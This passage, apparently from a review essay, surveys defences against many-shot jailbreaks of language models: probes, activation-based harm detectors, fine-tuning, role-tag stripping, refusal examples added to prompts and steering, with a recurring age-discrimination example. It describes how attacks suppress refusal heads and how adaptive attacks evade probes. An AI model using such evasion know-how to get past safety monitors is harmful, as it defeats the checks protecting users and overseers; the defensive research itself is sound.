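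For the job prompt, a linear probe could therefore detect the discrimination only after the model had compared decisions about similar applicants of different ages. The model must have done something like this if it is about to follow the pattern, but it may not have if it has only processed the prompt.

The evidence against this particular probe is stronger than the evidence against probes in general. Sadhu and colleagues mostly used a 1-billion-parameter model and built their probe from ten pairs of labelled examples for each source of data. A larger model might compare rules with cases more readily, and a more flexible probe might detect the result of that comparison. On kinds of data that neither had been trained on, their probe and a simple word-based classifier had the same average AUC, 0.728.

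### Does a harm signal survive an attack?

An attack that stops a model from refusing may still leave signs in its activations that the request is harmful. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for these signs in successful attacks on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They compared activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then measured how much each attention head contributed to it.

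Some of the heads, mostly in the early layers, normally contributed to refusal but became much less active under attack. Others, mostly in the middle layers, became more active. The text the attacker added around the harmful request caused both changes.

Suppressing eight heads of the first kind made Llama 3 comply with 95% of harmful requests it had previously refused, and Llama 2 with 82%. Suppressing about 20 randomly chosen heads produced rates of only 4% and 10%. So an attack can switch off refusal by suppressing a few heads while other signs of harm remain.

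The remaining signal was weaker, however. Across the middle layers, average activation along the refusal direction during attacks was about 72% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama 3 and 56% in Llama 2.

A detector built on such signals did well without any further training of the model. On a benchmark of adversarial prompts, it scored 0.976 with Gemma-2B, where 1 is perfect. Using the model's own refusals as the detector scored only 0.270. (The measure, F1, combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and here it is averaged over the harmful and harmless classes.)

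Among these probe studies, only Yin and colleagues report using many-shot attacks. They used them alongside several other kinds of attack to identify the heads, but their main results combine all the attacks. Only 378 successful attacks on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 remained from roughly 10,000 attempts, so there may have been few many-shot examples.

Other attacks can remove the signal that a probe relies on. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on a middle layer blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. Its threshold also didn't carry over to new harmless text. The probe flagged under 2% of the instructions used to set the threshold, but 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

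The two findings are compatible. Yin and colleagues selected attacks that had defeated the model's refusal, which an attack can do without hiding every sign of harm. An attacker who adapts to a defence has a reason to hide the signs the defence uses. Yin and colleagues' detector also combined signals from many places in the model, which may be harder to suppress than one probe's score.

Neither result shows what would happen with the job prompt, because the attacks in both studies started from openly harmful requests, which the model could recognise as harmful. When the harm is only in the pattern, the model may follow the pattern without its activations ever resembling those produced by a dangerous request.

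### Tracking a signal through the layers

Most probes use activations from one layer or combine several layers into one score. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, instead measure how a signal develops from layer to layer at the last token. For each layer l, they find a direction vₗ that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then calculate how closely the activations hₗ line up with it:

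pₗ = (hₗ·vₗ)/(|hₗ||vₗ|)

This value tended to start near zero and rise through the layers for harmful prompts, but it stayed flat or went up and down for harmless ones. The detector, HERALD, summarises the curve in seven numbers, including its final value, its total rise, how steadily it rises and the layer where it first becomes high. A very small neural network then uses these numbers to classify the prompt.

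HERALD with OLMo2-7B had an average F1 score of 89.3 out of 100 on eight benchmarks, compared with 87.8 for the best guard model. Its clearest success was on a set of jailbreaks, where it scored 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best guard model. It did worse than the best guard model on two sets of more ordinary user messages.

None of the eight benchmarks is a many-shot test. The curve shows change across the model's layers, not across the demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether suspicion grows from the first job decision to the fortieth. A researcher could measure that by repeating the calculation after each decision.

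Discrimination may be harder for HERALD to detect than other harms. For jailbreaks, HERALD's signal typically crossed the threshold at around layer 7 and rose in 83% of the steps between layers. For prompts involving social stereotypes, it crossed the threshold at around layer 19 and rose in only 58% of the steps.

### Waiting for the reply to start

Probes can also be used once the model has begun to answer. Its activations might show what it is doing more clearly then, because it has started to act on the prompt. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a probe on the first few tokens of the reply, mainly to stop attacks that write the beginning of a compliant answer for the model. Mitra reported strong results, but added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code left them unsupported. The experiments also didn't include many-shot attacks.

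Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those results. Some defences act only when a prompt's activations look different from those of harmless prompts. If an attack produces activations within the harmless range, such a defence can't detect it, however often it checks. This is nearly true by definition, but it applies to distributed patterns because a prompt made entirely of ordinary job decisions could easily produce activations within that range.

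Anthropic's probe provides better evidence that monitoring during a reply can work, but it has many tokens to score when a reply gives weapons instructions. In the job prompt, it would have only "reject" to score, and would have to detect from the activations at that point whether the applicant's age was the reason.

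## Can the effect of the demonstrations be cancelled without detecting them?

A defence that cancelled the effect of every demonstration would stop many-shot attacks, but it would also stop a model from learning to write capitals from three examples. A useful defence has to weaken harmful demonstrations more than harmless ones, even if it never flags a prompt. Developers can try to do this by changing the model's weights, adding text to the prompt, or altering activations while the model runs.

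### Training on short attacks

Anil and colleagues first checked whether more of the usual safety training would be enough. It raised the intercept of the power law, so an attacker needed more demonstrations, but it didn't reduce the slope.

They then fine-tuned a model to give harmless replies to many-shot attack prompts with up to ten demonstrations. In tests with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept rose again and the slope hardly changed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well, gave the same result on a smaller version of Claude 2.0, even when many-shot attacks made up half of the training prompts.

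A higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But Anil and colleagues also found that the attack needs fewer demonstrations when combined with another kind of jailbreak, so an attacker could offset some of the training's effect.

### Training on longer attacks

Ackerman and Panickssery got a more encouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it on attacks containing 8 to 49 harmful answers or 8 to 65 insults. Each attack ended with the assistant breaking the pattern by refusing or answering politely. The roughly 4,000 training examples also included ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks to preserve the model's other abilities.

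They combined this training with role-tag stripping, which deletes the special tokens for the user and assistant roles from user input so that users can't forge the assistant's turns. An attacker can still mark turns with made-up labels in plain text, so the tests of stripping used attacks with random made-up labels, as did half of the training attacks.

The table shows the slope of the harmful answer's log NLL as the number of demonstrations grew. A negative slope means more demonstrations made the harmful answer more likely.

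| Defence | Harmful requests, same source as training | Harmful requests, new source A | Harmful requests, new source B | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripping | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Fine-tuning | −0.011 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Both | −0.013 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Stripping made the slope significantly flatter for all three sets of harmful requests, but not for insults, where the slope was −0.013 with or without it. Fine-tuning flattened the slopes further and removed the downward trend in three of the four sets. Adding stripping to fine-tuning didn't consistently improve the slope, but it made harmful answers slightly less likely in the longest attacks on three of the sets.

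The next table shows how many replies Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate after 48 demonstrations (28 for source B).

| Defence | Same source as training | New source A | New source B | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 29% | 21% | 96% |
| Stripping | 1% | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning | 2% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Both | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Stripping alone almost eliminated harmful answers in this test, but Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this was partly because a small model handles unfamiliar labels poorly. On Claude 2.0, a larger model, changing the labels made the attack, if anything, more effective. Stripping also does not affect the job prompt, which can list all its decisions in one user message without role labels.

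### Why the slopes disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery think their fine-tuning flattened the slope because the training attacks included made-up labels. They say that when these labels were left out, the model didn't generalise beyond its training set.

Attack length may matter just as much. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30, so most of their test attacks were longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 and tested on up to 48. Their flat slopes therefore show that a model can learn to resist attacks of the lengths it trained on. This is compatible with the earlier finding that training on short attacks doesn't protect against longer ones.

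Llama's context window in these experiments was only 8,192 tokens, which ruled out testing much longer attacks. For harmful requests from the same source as the training data, where the slope stayed negative, the attack is estimated to start working again at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. Many current models accept far longer inputs.

Another version of the training also had the model predict the forged assistant's harmful replies, in the hope that it would learn to tell them from its own. This version flattened the slopes even more, but Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned it because the model might have learned the harmful behaviour.

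### Side effects of training

The fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer benign requests that look toxic, and it refused toxic ones at least as often as before. It also kept its ability to learn one new task from demonstrations, each of which paired a string of 16 ones and zeros with 16 words, each "even" or "odd". With anywhere from 1 to 64 demonstrations, accuracy was essentially the same before and after fine-tuning.

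This is reassuring, but the training data included other number-sequence tasks, so the test was close to an ability the training was designed to preserve. The result doesn't show that the model could still learn, for example, an unfamiliar way of classifying customer complaints. Judges also preferred the original model's replies in long, friendly conversations by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style, since the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

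The type of training also affects how a model responds to harmless demonstrations. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed harmful demonstrations with ordinary questions and helpful answers, then asked a harmful question. They estimated that adding n harmless demonstrations multiplies the odds of a harmful request getting an answer by

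(n + 1)^b

where b depends on the model. For OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, b was 0.092 after the first stage of training, in which the model imitates good replies. At that value, 32 harmless demonstrations raise the odds by about 38%. After the next stage, which trains the model to prefer better replies over worse ones, b was indistinguishable from zero. So preference training may help a model separate being helpful from complying with harmful requests, though they could check this in only one family of models.

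b was about −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and about −0.20 in Gemma 4 31B, so 32 harmless demonstrations roughly halve the odds. These demonstrations were mostly unrelated to safety, which suggests that even ordinary helpful answers can count as evidence against a harmful pattern. Dai and Patel raise the possibility of using harmless demonstrations as a defence.

### Adding warnings and refusals to the prompt

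Defenders have mostly tried adding refusals instead. Anil and colleagues put examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests before an attack with 205 demonstrations. This lowered the attack's success rate on requests for help with deception only from 61% to 54%. Warning text before and after the attack reduced the rate to 2%.

This result doesn't show that warnings work better than examples, because the warning was the only addition that also appeared after the demonstrations. The experiments also don't show how much the warning would affect harmless prompts.

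The effect of harmful demonstrations depends on their position in the prompt. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in different orders. Putting the harmful ones last rather than first raised the rate of compliance with a harmful question by about 35 percentage points in Gemma 4, 19 in Llama 3.1 and 13 in OLMo 3.1. Putting them in the middle had about the same effect as putting them first, so the increase depended on whether any harmful demonstrations came shortly before the question. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied in any order.

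Safe demonstrations should therefore work better near the end of a prompt. Zhang and colleagues inserted eight of them between the attacker's demonstrations and the final question. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate of text attacks fell from 53% to 36%, but the model's average score on ordinary benchmarks also fell, from 72.1 to 70.3.

They reduced this drawback with a separate risk detector. Their system leaves low-risk prompts unchanged, adds safe demonstrations to uncertain ones, and can refuse high-risk ones. The success rate fell to 24%, with a benchmark score of 71.5. But this requires detection again, and the job prompt could easily get a low risk score.

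Adding examples can also weaken a written safety instruction. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared instructions that give the model the role of a safe assistant with instructions that give it the task of responding safely. Few-shot examples raised the share of safe replies by up to 4.5 percentage points with role instructions and lowered it by up to 21.2 points with task instructions. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. However, extra text should draw attention away from a role too, so this doesn't fully explain the difference. None of the six attacks they tested was many-shot.

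### One refusal after the question

SafeEnd, a defence by Chen and colleagues, puts a refusal even later in the prompt. After the final question of every prompt, it adds the same short example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. The table shows how often an attack with 32 demonstrations succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each position of the example.

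| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Before the demonstrations | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| In the middle of the demonstrations | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final question | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The example also reduced the attack's success rate on HarmBench from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Llama, the rate stayed at about 4% or less when the attack grew to 256 demonstrations. In the same tests, an older method that inserts ten refusal examples left Llama's rate at 55%, and two methods that fine-tune the model on safety conversations left it at 25% and 28%.

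The results are impressive for one short addition to the prompt. But the middle position was still among the demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't include a refusal immediately before the final question. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from the refusal being recent and how much from its coming after the question.

### Do harmful demonstrations act like fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues based SafeEnd on a theory about how the attack changes activations. They put 1 to 16 harmful demonstrations before the same harmful question and recorded activations at the prompt's last token. They plotted the activations along the two directions that accounted for most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless requests.

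With one demonstration, the activations were close to those of harmful requests. They moved steadily towards those of harmless requests with two, four and eight, and were entirely on the harmless side with 16. This drift occurred in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The plots don't show whether harmless demonstrations would have moved the activations the same way, perhaps by changing the prompt's length or format. An attack can also still fail after the activations cross to the harmless side. Qwen's activations had crossed by 16 demonstrations, but the highest success rate reported for the plain attack on HarmBench was 39.5%.

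To explain the drift, they argue that harmful demonstrations act like temporary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a harmful answer changes the model's weights in the direction that makes this answer more likely. If demonstrations have a similar effect, the change in the activations Z at the question is approximately

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N)(J∇L₁ + J∇L₂ + … + J∇L_N)

Here N is the number of demonstrations, and η is the size of the step. Each ∇L is the direction in the weights that increases the model's error on one harmful answer, so the minus sign means a step that reduces the error. J converts a change in the weights into a change in the activations. On this account, a refusal example adds a step back towards safety:

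total change = harmful change + safe change

The derivation assumes the central claim instead of proving it, because it defines the activations after the demonstrations as those the model would have after a small fine-tuning step.

As written, the formula also doesn't predict the drift, because it divides by N and so gives the average effect of the demonstrations. If they all push in the same direction, 16 demonstrations move the activations no further than one does, unless η grows with N.

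The formula also doesn't explain why position matters so much. A sum is the same in any order, so the refusal example should work equally well before or after the demonstrations. In the experiments, the success rate was 58.0% with the example in one position and 4.2% with it in the other.

The biggest problem is that, in the theory, the safe change happens at the question, but text added after the question can't alter the activations there.

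The effect must occur later, most importantly at the last token before the answer, where the model gathers information about the task. A simpler explanation is that the model tends to follow the most recent example of the assistant's behaviour, which SafeEnd ensures is a refusal. This is still an inference, which researchers could test by measuring and altering the activations at that last token with SafeEnd in place.

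### Does the model still answer the right question?

With SafeEnd, the last request in the prompt is about bypassing security checks and already has a reply, so the model has to go back to the question before that request.

The model apparently does answer the right question when the question is ordinary. Llama's score on a set of school maths problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, which would be very unlikely if it kept answering the wrong question. Its scores on two tests with long documents fell by 0.4 points or less. On two sets of harmless requests, its refusal rates rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%.

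It is less clear what the model does during an attack. Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 mainly to judge whether a reply was unsafe, so a model that repeated the refusal without considering the original question would also count as a success. That would be acceptable for a harmful question, but a user with 200 translation examples needs the next translation. The tests of ordinary performance include long documents but not long lists of demonstrations, so they don't show whether SafeEnd interferes with many-shot learning.

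Chen and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about the defence, and they leave more adaptive attackers to future work. Two of their other attacks adjust to the model's replies over several turns, and SafeEnd reduced both to a 0% success rate on all four models in the main tests. But neither attack was designed around SafeEnd's refusal example, which is published and the same every time, so an attacker could prepare for it.

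SafeEnd probably wouldn't help with the job prompt. It hardly changes how a model answers ordinary questions, and a request to assess one more applicant looks ordinary. A refusal to help someone bypass security checks also has little to do with age discrimination. A warning that told the model to ignore applicants' ages might work better, but the defender would have to anticipate that kind of harm.

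### Pushing the activations towards safety

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. Ackerman and Panickssery tried this with vectors meant to represent the difference between the user's text and the model's own. They hoped the model would recognise that it hadn't written the forged assistant replies.

They varied the vectors, layers and strengths, and tried altering the activations of the input as well as the output. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted ordinary in-context learning. Training the model with the vectors in place didn't reliably beat fine-tuning alone. In one experiment, the model learned to distinguish perfectly between tokens carrying the user vector and those carrying the assistant vector, but this didn't help it resist many-shot attacks.

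Bigelow and colleagues offer a reason why steering might not be enough even when it works. Steering with strength m adds a constant term, am, to their formula:

log odds after n demonstrations = log prior odds + am + g n^β

Suppose the log prior odds are −10, g is 1 and β is 0.5. Without steering, the unwanted behaviour reaches a probability of 50% after 100 demonstrations, because √100 is 10, which brings the log odds to 0. If steering subtracts 5 from the log odds, the attacker needs 225 demonstrations to reach the same probability. If it subtracts 10, the attacker needs 400. Steering therefore increases the number of demonstrations the attack needs, much like a higher intercept, but enough demonstrations still overcome it.

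The measurements on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fit this account. With many demonstrations, the model gave the unwanted answer almost every time at every steering strength in the main tests. A defender can't solve this by steering ever more strongly, because the effect became unpredictable when the strength was too high. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. All of these results come from short yes-or-no answers.

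### Editing a task stored in many places

Another possible defence is to overwrite the task that the demonstrations set. Cheng and Zhang's single-token swaps failed, which suggests that editing one demonstration token would achieve little. This is an inference from harmless toy tasks, and no published study appears to have tested such edits as a defence against many-shot attacks.

The last token before the answer, where Hendel and colleagues' edits worked, looks like a better target. But results from Li and colleagues and from Xiong and colleagues suggest that a defence might have to keep editing throughout a long harmful reply.

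The defender would also have to choose what replaces the task. A neutral vector would erase harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Removing only the harmful part would be possible only if the model represents that part separately, which it may not do in the job prompt.

Overwriting nearly all the demonstrations in the early layers would avoid relying on a single position. However, the defender would need to know which tokens belonged to the demonstrations and whether the task was harmful. Deleting the demonstrations from the prompt would then be simpler.
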